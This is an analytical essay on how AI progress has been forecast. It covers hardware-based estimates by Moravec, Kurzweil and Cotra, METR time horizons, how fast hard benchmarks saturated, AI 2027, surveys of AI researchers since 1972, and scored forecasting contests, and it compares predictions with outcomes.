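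Moravec's forecasts about how people would use the hardware were partly right. He expected factories to train programs on large computers and then copy the results into many cheaper machines, which is close to how companies now produce and distribute AI models. But he thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to doing what one person could do. Companies now spend far more than that on training a model, because millions of people can then use copies of it. Moravec had described this copying but didn't consider how it could justify the expense.

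He also expected robots to advance first. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Although he placed social interaction and hand-eye coordination together on the peaks, machines now hold conversations much better than they handle household objects.

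### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. He predicted that an affordable computer would match this in 2019.

The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared Kurzweil's forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and could do 11 trillion operations a second, which was about 1,800 times too slow. Several graphics cards would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The same machine would have met Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, so whether hardware had reached "brain level" by 2019 depended on which estimate was used.

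In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered his estimate to about 10^16 calculations a second and relied more on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Any one technology follows an S-curve, with slow progress, then rapid growth, then a plateau. Kurzweil argued that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so progress across the whole series stays exponential. Fisher and Severini explain that he traced this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expected human and machine intelligence to merge in an event he called the Singularity.

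The history of computing gives this argument some support, since transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. But past replacements don't guarantee that the next will arrive on time. The argument is weaker still when it covers chemistry, evolution and technology together, because whoever draws the graph has to choose which events to plot.

### How Kurzweil and outside raters graded his predictions

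Kurzweil has published more checkable predictions than almost any other forecaster of AI. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed all 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two. This count is the source of the 86% accuracy rate that people often repeat, as *futurist predictions* notes.

Outside raters were much less generous:

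| Predictions | Rater | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | Up to 14% |
| For 2009 | First group of volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| For 2019 | Volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers' figures for 2009 come from *Assessing Kurzweil*, and those for 2019 from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The remaining answers were "cannot decide". Thirty-four volunteers made more than 3,000 judgements on 105 predictions for 2019, so the low score does not depend on one hostile reader.

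Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions hard to score. But vagueness doesn't explain all the failures on the 2019 list. Kurzweil was plainly wrong in predicting that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes, and that convincing artificial touch would be widely available.

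Several of the misses rest on one mistaken assumption about virtual reality, so they are not independent errors. It is also hard to say how much skill a score of 42% shows without a simple method's score on the same list to compare it with. The results do show that a reliable trend in computing power was not enough for Kurzweil to predict which products people would build and buy.

### Cotra's biological anchors

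Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much was needed to train one. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was about transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

She started from a colleague's estimate that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, and allowed a machine roughly ten times as much. Then she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate the total computing needed for training:

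| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computing as a brain does while a person grows up, roughly 10^24 operations before adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network | A network of about the brain's power learns as existing networks do, with three versions for how long it must wait for feedback | 65% in total |
| Genome | The program has about as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
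| Evolution | It takes as much computing as all nervous systems did over evolutionary history, roughly 10^41 operations | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The lifetime figure comes from multiplying 10^15 operations a second by about a billion seconds, or 32 years. It differs from the evolution figure by a factor of 10^17, so her forecast depended heavily on her weights.

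Cotra then projected hardware prices, spending on the largest training run, and the efficiency of training methods. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Later measurements support Ajeya Cotra's 2020 assumption about hardware prices better than her assumption about efficiency. She expected the computing that one dollar buys to double every two and a half years, which was close to what Epoch AI found for graphics processors. She also expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which was too cautious for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months.

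If the computing power needed for training halves every two and a half years, it falls about fivefold in six years. If it halves every eight months, it falls about 500-fold. That hundredfold difference is enough to change the forecast date by years, but it is small compared with the range covered by the anchors. The first large error to show up was in this ordinary trend, although most of the argument had been about the biological comparison.

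### Why enough computing might or might not be enough

A forecaster who correctly estimates the brain's computing power and the future price of computing can predict when a computer that powerful will be affordable, but must still explain how it would become intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala call such forecasts the "Moore's law hence AI" type, after the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. They point out that the argument works only if reaching AI takes steady effort and no new insight, and that forecasters often give no reasons for believing this.

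John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, disagreed. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that researchers still needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, hardware trends could not predict when human-level AI would arrive.

Moravec based his view partly on the history of computing. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought smaller and cheaper machines. He thought this explained the slow progress of those decades. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across country.

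Hanson replied that Moravec had picked fields such as vision and speech, which many AI researchers avoided because they needed so much computing. Other researchers had chosen problems where they thought the main thing lacking was knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, called speed only one necessary condition and pointed out that Japan's failed Fifth Generation project had stressed how many logical inferences its machines would make per second.

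Moravec's other reason was evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error, through small steps that were each useful, and he estimated that it needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments. He argued that engineers should be able to repeat such a search and could copy some of the answers from biology. Cotra's evolution anchor is a version of this argument that adds an estimate of the computation required. The argument makes human-level AI look possible, but it gives only a loose upper limit on the effort and assumes that someone could build a suitable environment for the search.

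Kurzweil expected brain scans to give researchers effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The software arrived in the form of today's language models, but it came from training networks on text rather than from the brain scanning on which he had based his date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines. He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the number of operations in one is little guide to the number needed in the other. If he is right, correcting Moravec's retina estimate or Cotra's anchors would not make their forecast dates more accurate. But hardware does limit what researchers can try. The methods behind current models would have been useless on a 1 MIPS machine, so McCarthy was wrong about at least this way of building AI.

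In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that developers will keep improving AI mainly through more computing, more data and better learning methods. They give evidence that these inputs drove past progress, that they can keep growing until about 2030, and that this growth will probably keep making AI more capable. They also argue that no rival approach is close to replacing the current one.

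Offering this argument is much better than saying nothing, and its five-year limit makes it easier to check. It still depends on an existing pattern continuing, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their plans if a new approach replaced the current one. They do not use the argument to set a firm date for human-level AI.

The link between computing and capability is hard to measure for recent models because companies keep their training computing figures secret. Costa examined 62 selected systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a public estimate of training computing and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a public estimate of training computing.

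### What METR's time horizon measures

Many forecasters now avoid this problem by extrapolating the performance of AI systems directly. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times how long skilled people take to do them. It runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

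A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for five hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. The horizon for 80% success is considerably shorter.

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the company Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Suppose someone wants to know when a model will reach 167 hours, about one working month. That is 10,020 minutes, roughly 31 times as long, which takes almost exactly five doublings. METR published different doubling times for different periods, and each gives a different date:

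| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | About 975 days | July 2028 |

Extrapolating from the same organisation's test and the same starting model gives dates seventeen months apart, depending on whether the recent or the longer-term rate is used. The curve doesn't show whether the recent speed-up is temporary. If it is, the longer-term rate is safer, but the recent rate is the better guide if something lasting changed around 2024, such as the way companies train models to reason.

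The starting value is uncertain too. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on the older version of the test, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The bottom of that range is about six and a half doublings away from a working month, and the top is about three. At 89 days per doubling, that difference alone moves the forecast date by about ten months.

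In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce 320 minutes to 256 and add about a third of a doubling to the forecast, or 29 days at the fastest rate. The correction therefore affected this forecast less than the choice of period did.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take about 15 months, instead of 20 at a constant four months each. After about 27 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, which is a reason not to extend it far. A straight line on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem but could still be wrong.

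Early results for 2026 were above the fastest of the three trends. At 89 days per doubling, a model released in early February would have reached about nine and a half hours, but METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve. It then measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because they include too few long ones.

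A forecast of 167 hours is therefore about ten times the longest duration the test can measure. Checking it will require longer tasks, and adding them may change the scale. Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, while a month of ordinary work includes unclear instructions, colleagues and delayed consequences. A model that reaches 167 hours on the test may still be unable to replace an employee for a month.

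Other estimates don't provide much of an independent check. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's programme. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, but it used METR's 80% horizon. If METR's tasks favour the kind of work that models learn quickly, all of these estimates will share the same error.

### How quickly hard tests ran out

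Test designers have tried to write questions that would stay difficult for years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose text language models mostly drafted and people checked, found that leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years. Several recent ones lasted less than that:

| Test | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between them |
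|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles with a hidden rule | Below 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the number in Tier 4 fell from 50 to 43. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier exhausted. The correction affects the exact rate of progress, but it could not account for the whole rise from 5% to 97.6%.

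The ARC-AGI tests are particularly relevant to the dispute about insight. Their designers wanted problems that are easy for people but hard for AI because they require learning something new on the spot. Shah and colleagues note that Cotra had expected machines to lag behind people in this kind of learning for a long time. Judging by the scores, the lag seems to have been shorter than she expected, at least for puzzles and games.

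Percentages are hard to extrapolate because they cannot go above 100. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to about 30% in late July. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 40% in early September. A line through the same scores on a log-odds scale, which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, reaches about 66%. The actual score was 62.7%. Two scores are too few to recommend either method, and it is easy to choose the better one once the result is known. The choice of scale also mattered when Costa compared six models' scores on two versions of a knowledge test. The fitted slope was close to 1 on the log-odds scale and almost 2 on a logarithmic scale.

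GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The scores differed because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the test, passes it each new screen and manages what it keeps from earlier moves. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

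The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% figure may be more useful to someone who wants to know what the complete product can do. Anyone forecasting an ARC-AGI-3 score therefore has to specify the harness and the version of the test.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. It drew partly on METR's trend and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. In the story, an AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligent systems follow around the end of that year. The scenario was not the authors' median forecast, and some of them expected these events to take longer.

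AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. The best models that summer scored about 75%. OpenAI later found that many of the hardest problems in the test had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario, AI 2027. Measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario put the superhuman programmer 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. This calculation is rough because progress speeds up in the scenario, so an early delay need not stretch the later steps by the same amount.

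The *AI 2027* team graded its own work, as Kurzweil did, but reported that the actual numbers had fallen short of its forecasts. The grades cover the least surprising part of the story, in which AI agents improve and companies spend more on computing. The claims that made *AI 2027* famous are about 2027, so they could not yet be graded in early October 2026.

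## Surveys of AI researchers since 1972

The *AI 2027* forecasts came from five people who chose to publish their views. A survey also reaches researchers who would never write a forecast, so its results aren't limited to published predictions. They still depend on who replies and how the questions are worded.

### Michie's poll of 1972

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI answered a poll about its future. Donald Michie, a professor at Edinburgh, reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), which is still the main source for them. Respondents estimated how many years it would be before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" existed. Michie gives no response rate and does not define "adult human level". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

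More than fifty years have passed, so each group of answers now has a result:

| When respondents expected adult human-level machines | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years, by 1992 | 27% | Wrong |
| In 20 to 50 years, between 1992 and 2022 | 32% | Wrong, unless the language models of 2022 count |
| In more than 50 years, after 2022 | 42% | Right that it would take more than 50 years |

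The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median answer was 20 to 50 years, so the typical respondent was too optimistic.

It is hard to say how far off the predictions made in 1972 were, because researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists yet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, and 22.3% said that it already existed. Most of the others thought it was still to come, and 3.9% thought nobody could build it. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews defined it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. If the researchers who said it already existed are right, anyone who predicted "fifty years" in 1972 was wrong by four years at most.

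Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the 1972 poll to question early researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. By the end of 2022, more of the predicted dates had passed and that share had fallen to 42%, which is still a large minority in a field best known for the forecasts of Simon and Minsky.

Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress was "lacking at present", so he could only record samples of opinion. He reported that about half of those who answered the poll's question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial".

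### The 2006 Dartmouth poll and Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. Participants voted on when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". About 18% chose a date within fifty years, 41% said more than fifty years and 41% said never, so the median answer was more than fifty years. The poll has no published response rate.

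These voters look much more pessimistic than the computer scientists surveyed in 1972, 59% of whom expected human-level machines within fifty years. The wording may explain part of the difference. Someone who expects machines to do all intellectual work might still doubt that they will simulate every aspect of intelligence, particularly if that includes feeling or consciousness. Fifty years from the vote is 2056, so most of the answers cannot be scored yet.

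In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a survey they had carried out in 2012 and 2013. It defined high-level machine intelligence more clearly, as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing.

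| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
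| All four groups | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence probably find it more plausible than most AI researchers do. They supplied 42% of the replies and lowered the combined date to 2040. The most cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion, but only 29 of them replied.

The combined median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of a machine that could do most professions and 2075 for a 90% chance. No such machine existed in 2022, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, since respondents had given that outcome a 90% chance.

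### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers nearly the same questions four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. From 2023 it invited authors from six leading conferences and journals.

In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They consider whether people could build the machines, even if no one would use them.

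| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

The results of the December 2024 survey appeared only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. The team kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

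Each year in the table is the one in which the group's average estimate of the chance of such machines reached 50%. People often call these years medians, though they are not simply the middle answers. In the published analyses, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the chance rises over time, and then averaged the curves. If three people put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so 2042 is the group's date, although only one of the three would have given it.

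The date moved two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, or thirteen using Sarma and colleagues' figure of 2060 for 2022. The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider choice of conferences in 2023 may also have contributed, but it can't explain the further five-year shift between 2023 and 2024, because AI Impacts drew on the same six venues both times.

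### How the 2016 milestone forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for human-level machines, but the 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and machines have since done several of them. Each respondent gave forecasts for only a few of the tasks. The forecasts below come from the paper on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Each is the approximate year by which the combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

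| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Is the outcome in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker | Somewhat: it never entered the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Missed: SpeedFolding, a fast robot system of late 2022, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour | No |
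| Write simple programs in Python, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021: OpenAI's Codex | Slightly: the question specified examples of sorted lists as input, and Codex usually worked from a description |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020: DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 games | Somewhat: the 57 are a standard set, and Atari had many more |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 2023: GPT-4, which got the top grade in an American school history exam that includes essays | Slightly: newer detectors also look for machine writing |
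| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2050 | 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 | Somewhat: its developers ran it outside the contest, with a great deal of computing |

Five of the six milestones were reached earlier than forecast. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too cautious, nearly as far off as Simon's chess forecast, which was 30 years too optimistic. The poker forecast was nearly right.

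If machines do a task before its 50% date, that doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, because respondents gave it an even chance of happening. If they were well calibrated, machines should do about half of the 32 tasks before their dates. These six can't show whether that will happen, because choosing tasks with clear outcomes favours the ones machines have already done, and a forecast for 2050 can prove too late by 2026 but can't yet prove too early. The Putnam result does show that researchers could badly underestimate progress in a field close to their own.

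Forecasts for other tasks are harder to score. The forecast was 2022 for a program that could beat the best human players of StarCraft II, a strategy game, at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the active players on the game's European server, but it had not beaten the best of them consistently, and it received data directly from the game. Whether the forecast came true three years early or failed in 2022 depends on how strictly those conditions are applied. For Go, AI Impacts required the program to learn from no more games than a human champion plays, to avoid asking about something AlphaGo had just done. That forecast is for about 2034.

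The 2023 survey added new tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that an AI system could do each of these by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model on its own, and make a song that people could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

### All tasks and all occupations

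AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. For them, the event was full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, because occupations are made up of tasks. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in every survey it was more than fifty years later:

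| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio reports that the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute. One likely cause is the order of the questions. People in the occupations group first estimated when particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This made them think about a hard case just before they gave their answer. In 2016 the combined forecast was more than 80 years for automating AI research, but only 45 years for automating every task, including AI research.

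Respondents may also pay little attention to the exact definition. In a related 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median date was 2060, almost the same as in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which used the much higher bar of every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats the 2019 survey as largely not comparable because Zhang and colleagues had changed so many of the questions.

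Quoting only the 2042 date omits an answer from the same survey that is 56 years later. The direction of change is better supported than either date, because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, by 17 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, so they should lead to the same forecast, but the answers for fixed periods implied later dates.

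Suppose one group of researchers, asked when the chance of human-level machines will reach 50%, says 2045. A similar group, asked for the chance by 2045, might say 35%, which implies a 50% date some years later. One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 50% or 90% chance encourages people to assume that the event will happen, while asking about a near date invites a low probability. Nobody can tell yet which form of the question gives more accurate answers about human-level machines.

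AI Impacts asked about both fixed probabilities and fixed years and combined the results, which reduces the effect of either form of question. Müller and Bostrom asked only about fixed probabilities, so their date of 2040 might have been later if they had asked about fixed years.

### Who replies

The response rate in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. At a rate that low, the replies alone are weak evidence of what everyone invited thinks. If 10% reply and 60% of them expect some event by 2050, the share among all those invited could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on what the other 90% think. The true figure is probably not near either end, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

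*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results. One reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk might not have opened the survey. This would most directly affect the answers about risk, but it could also affect the predicted dates if people who expect slow progress worry less. The survey team found that most of the groups it compared replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about differences the team could observe, but the team could not compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

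Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The 2024 survey probably also had a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks it included too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced models, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents. Those researchers see new systems first and may expect faster progress, though they also have money and reputation at stake.

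### Knowing a field and forecasting it

AI researchers know which methods work and where current systems fail. To predict when a machine will be able to do every human task, they also have to judge how much companies will spend, how fast chips will improve, and how hard the remaining work is in fields they have never studied. In a 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected such machines in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Both groups had published at the same two conferences, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year difference. Forecasts differed little between respondents with many citations and those with few.

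Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the 2023 survey team making much the same point. The team wrote that expert predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth" but could be one important source of evidence. Surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe, and how much they disagree, than of what will happen. In the Cybernews poll, for example, 52.4% thought that artificial general intelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. McCarthy and Moravec also disagreed about this in the 1970s.

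The published results of these surveys also combine the answers of hundreds or thousands of people, so readers cannot identify which respondents correctly predicted the date of the Putnam milestone and give their other forecasts more weight. That requires asking the same people many questions and scoring their answers, which is easier with a standing panel like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

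## Forecasting contests scored against AI results since 2021

In a forecasting contest, many people answer the same questions with probabilities. The organisers decide in advance how each question will be resolved, then pay or rank the forecasters by accuracy. Most deadlines are only a few years away, so the organisers can score forecasters while their longer-range forecasts are still open. The surveys of AI researchers offered little reward for accuracy, and their main questions concern machines that may be decades away.

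Forecasters in contests about test scores usually give a range as well as a central estimate. A forecaster's 95th percentile, for example, is the score they think the result has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the forecaster is well calibrated, results should exceed that score on about one question in twenty.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had produced a test called MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize fund of $5,000 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

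MATH consists of competition problems with written answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasts for these two tests were much too low:

| Deadline | Test | Hypermind's central forecast | Result | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
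| June 2023 | MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | Far above the range |
| June 2025 | MATH | 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60% | At least 94.8% | Far above the range |

The forecast for 2023 dates from July 2022, about a month before that round closed, and the other three date from 2021. The 94.8% comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate question about the best score before January 2025. The Metaculus crowd's final median was 95%, but people could revise their answers until the deadline, so it is weak evidence of how well they had foreseen the result.

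The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters' 2022 predictions would have looked much more accurate, but their forecast for 2025 would still have been wrong.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without this restriction. Samotsvety put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

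A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the forecasters had neglected the history of other tests. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Few models had been tested on MATH by 2021, which was another reason to allow for a large jump. But AI researchers might not have done better. Steinhardt himself had thought the forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

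The other two tests were less surprising. Scores on recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than forecast, while those on recognising images altered to fool the model rose somewhat more slowly.

Before the second round, Steinhardt published his own forecasts and his reasons for them. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's new range covered the MATH result but missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had warned in July 2022 that Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

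Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had identified most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His forecast for 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. Systems had reached 94.8% by the end of that year, above his median but below his 95th percentile. Two tests are too few to show that he is a better forecaster than the people on Hypermind, but he and the Metaculus crowd adjusted their forecasts after the first surprise.

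### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and others were experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading each other.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

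| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, a contest for school students, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The four misses are not independent, because they all resulted from rapid progress in language models. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would probably have missed all four.

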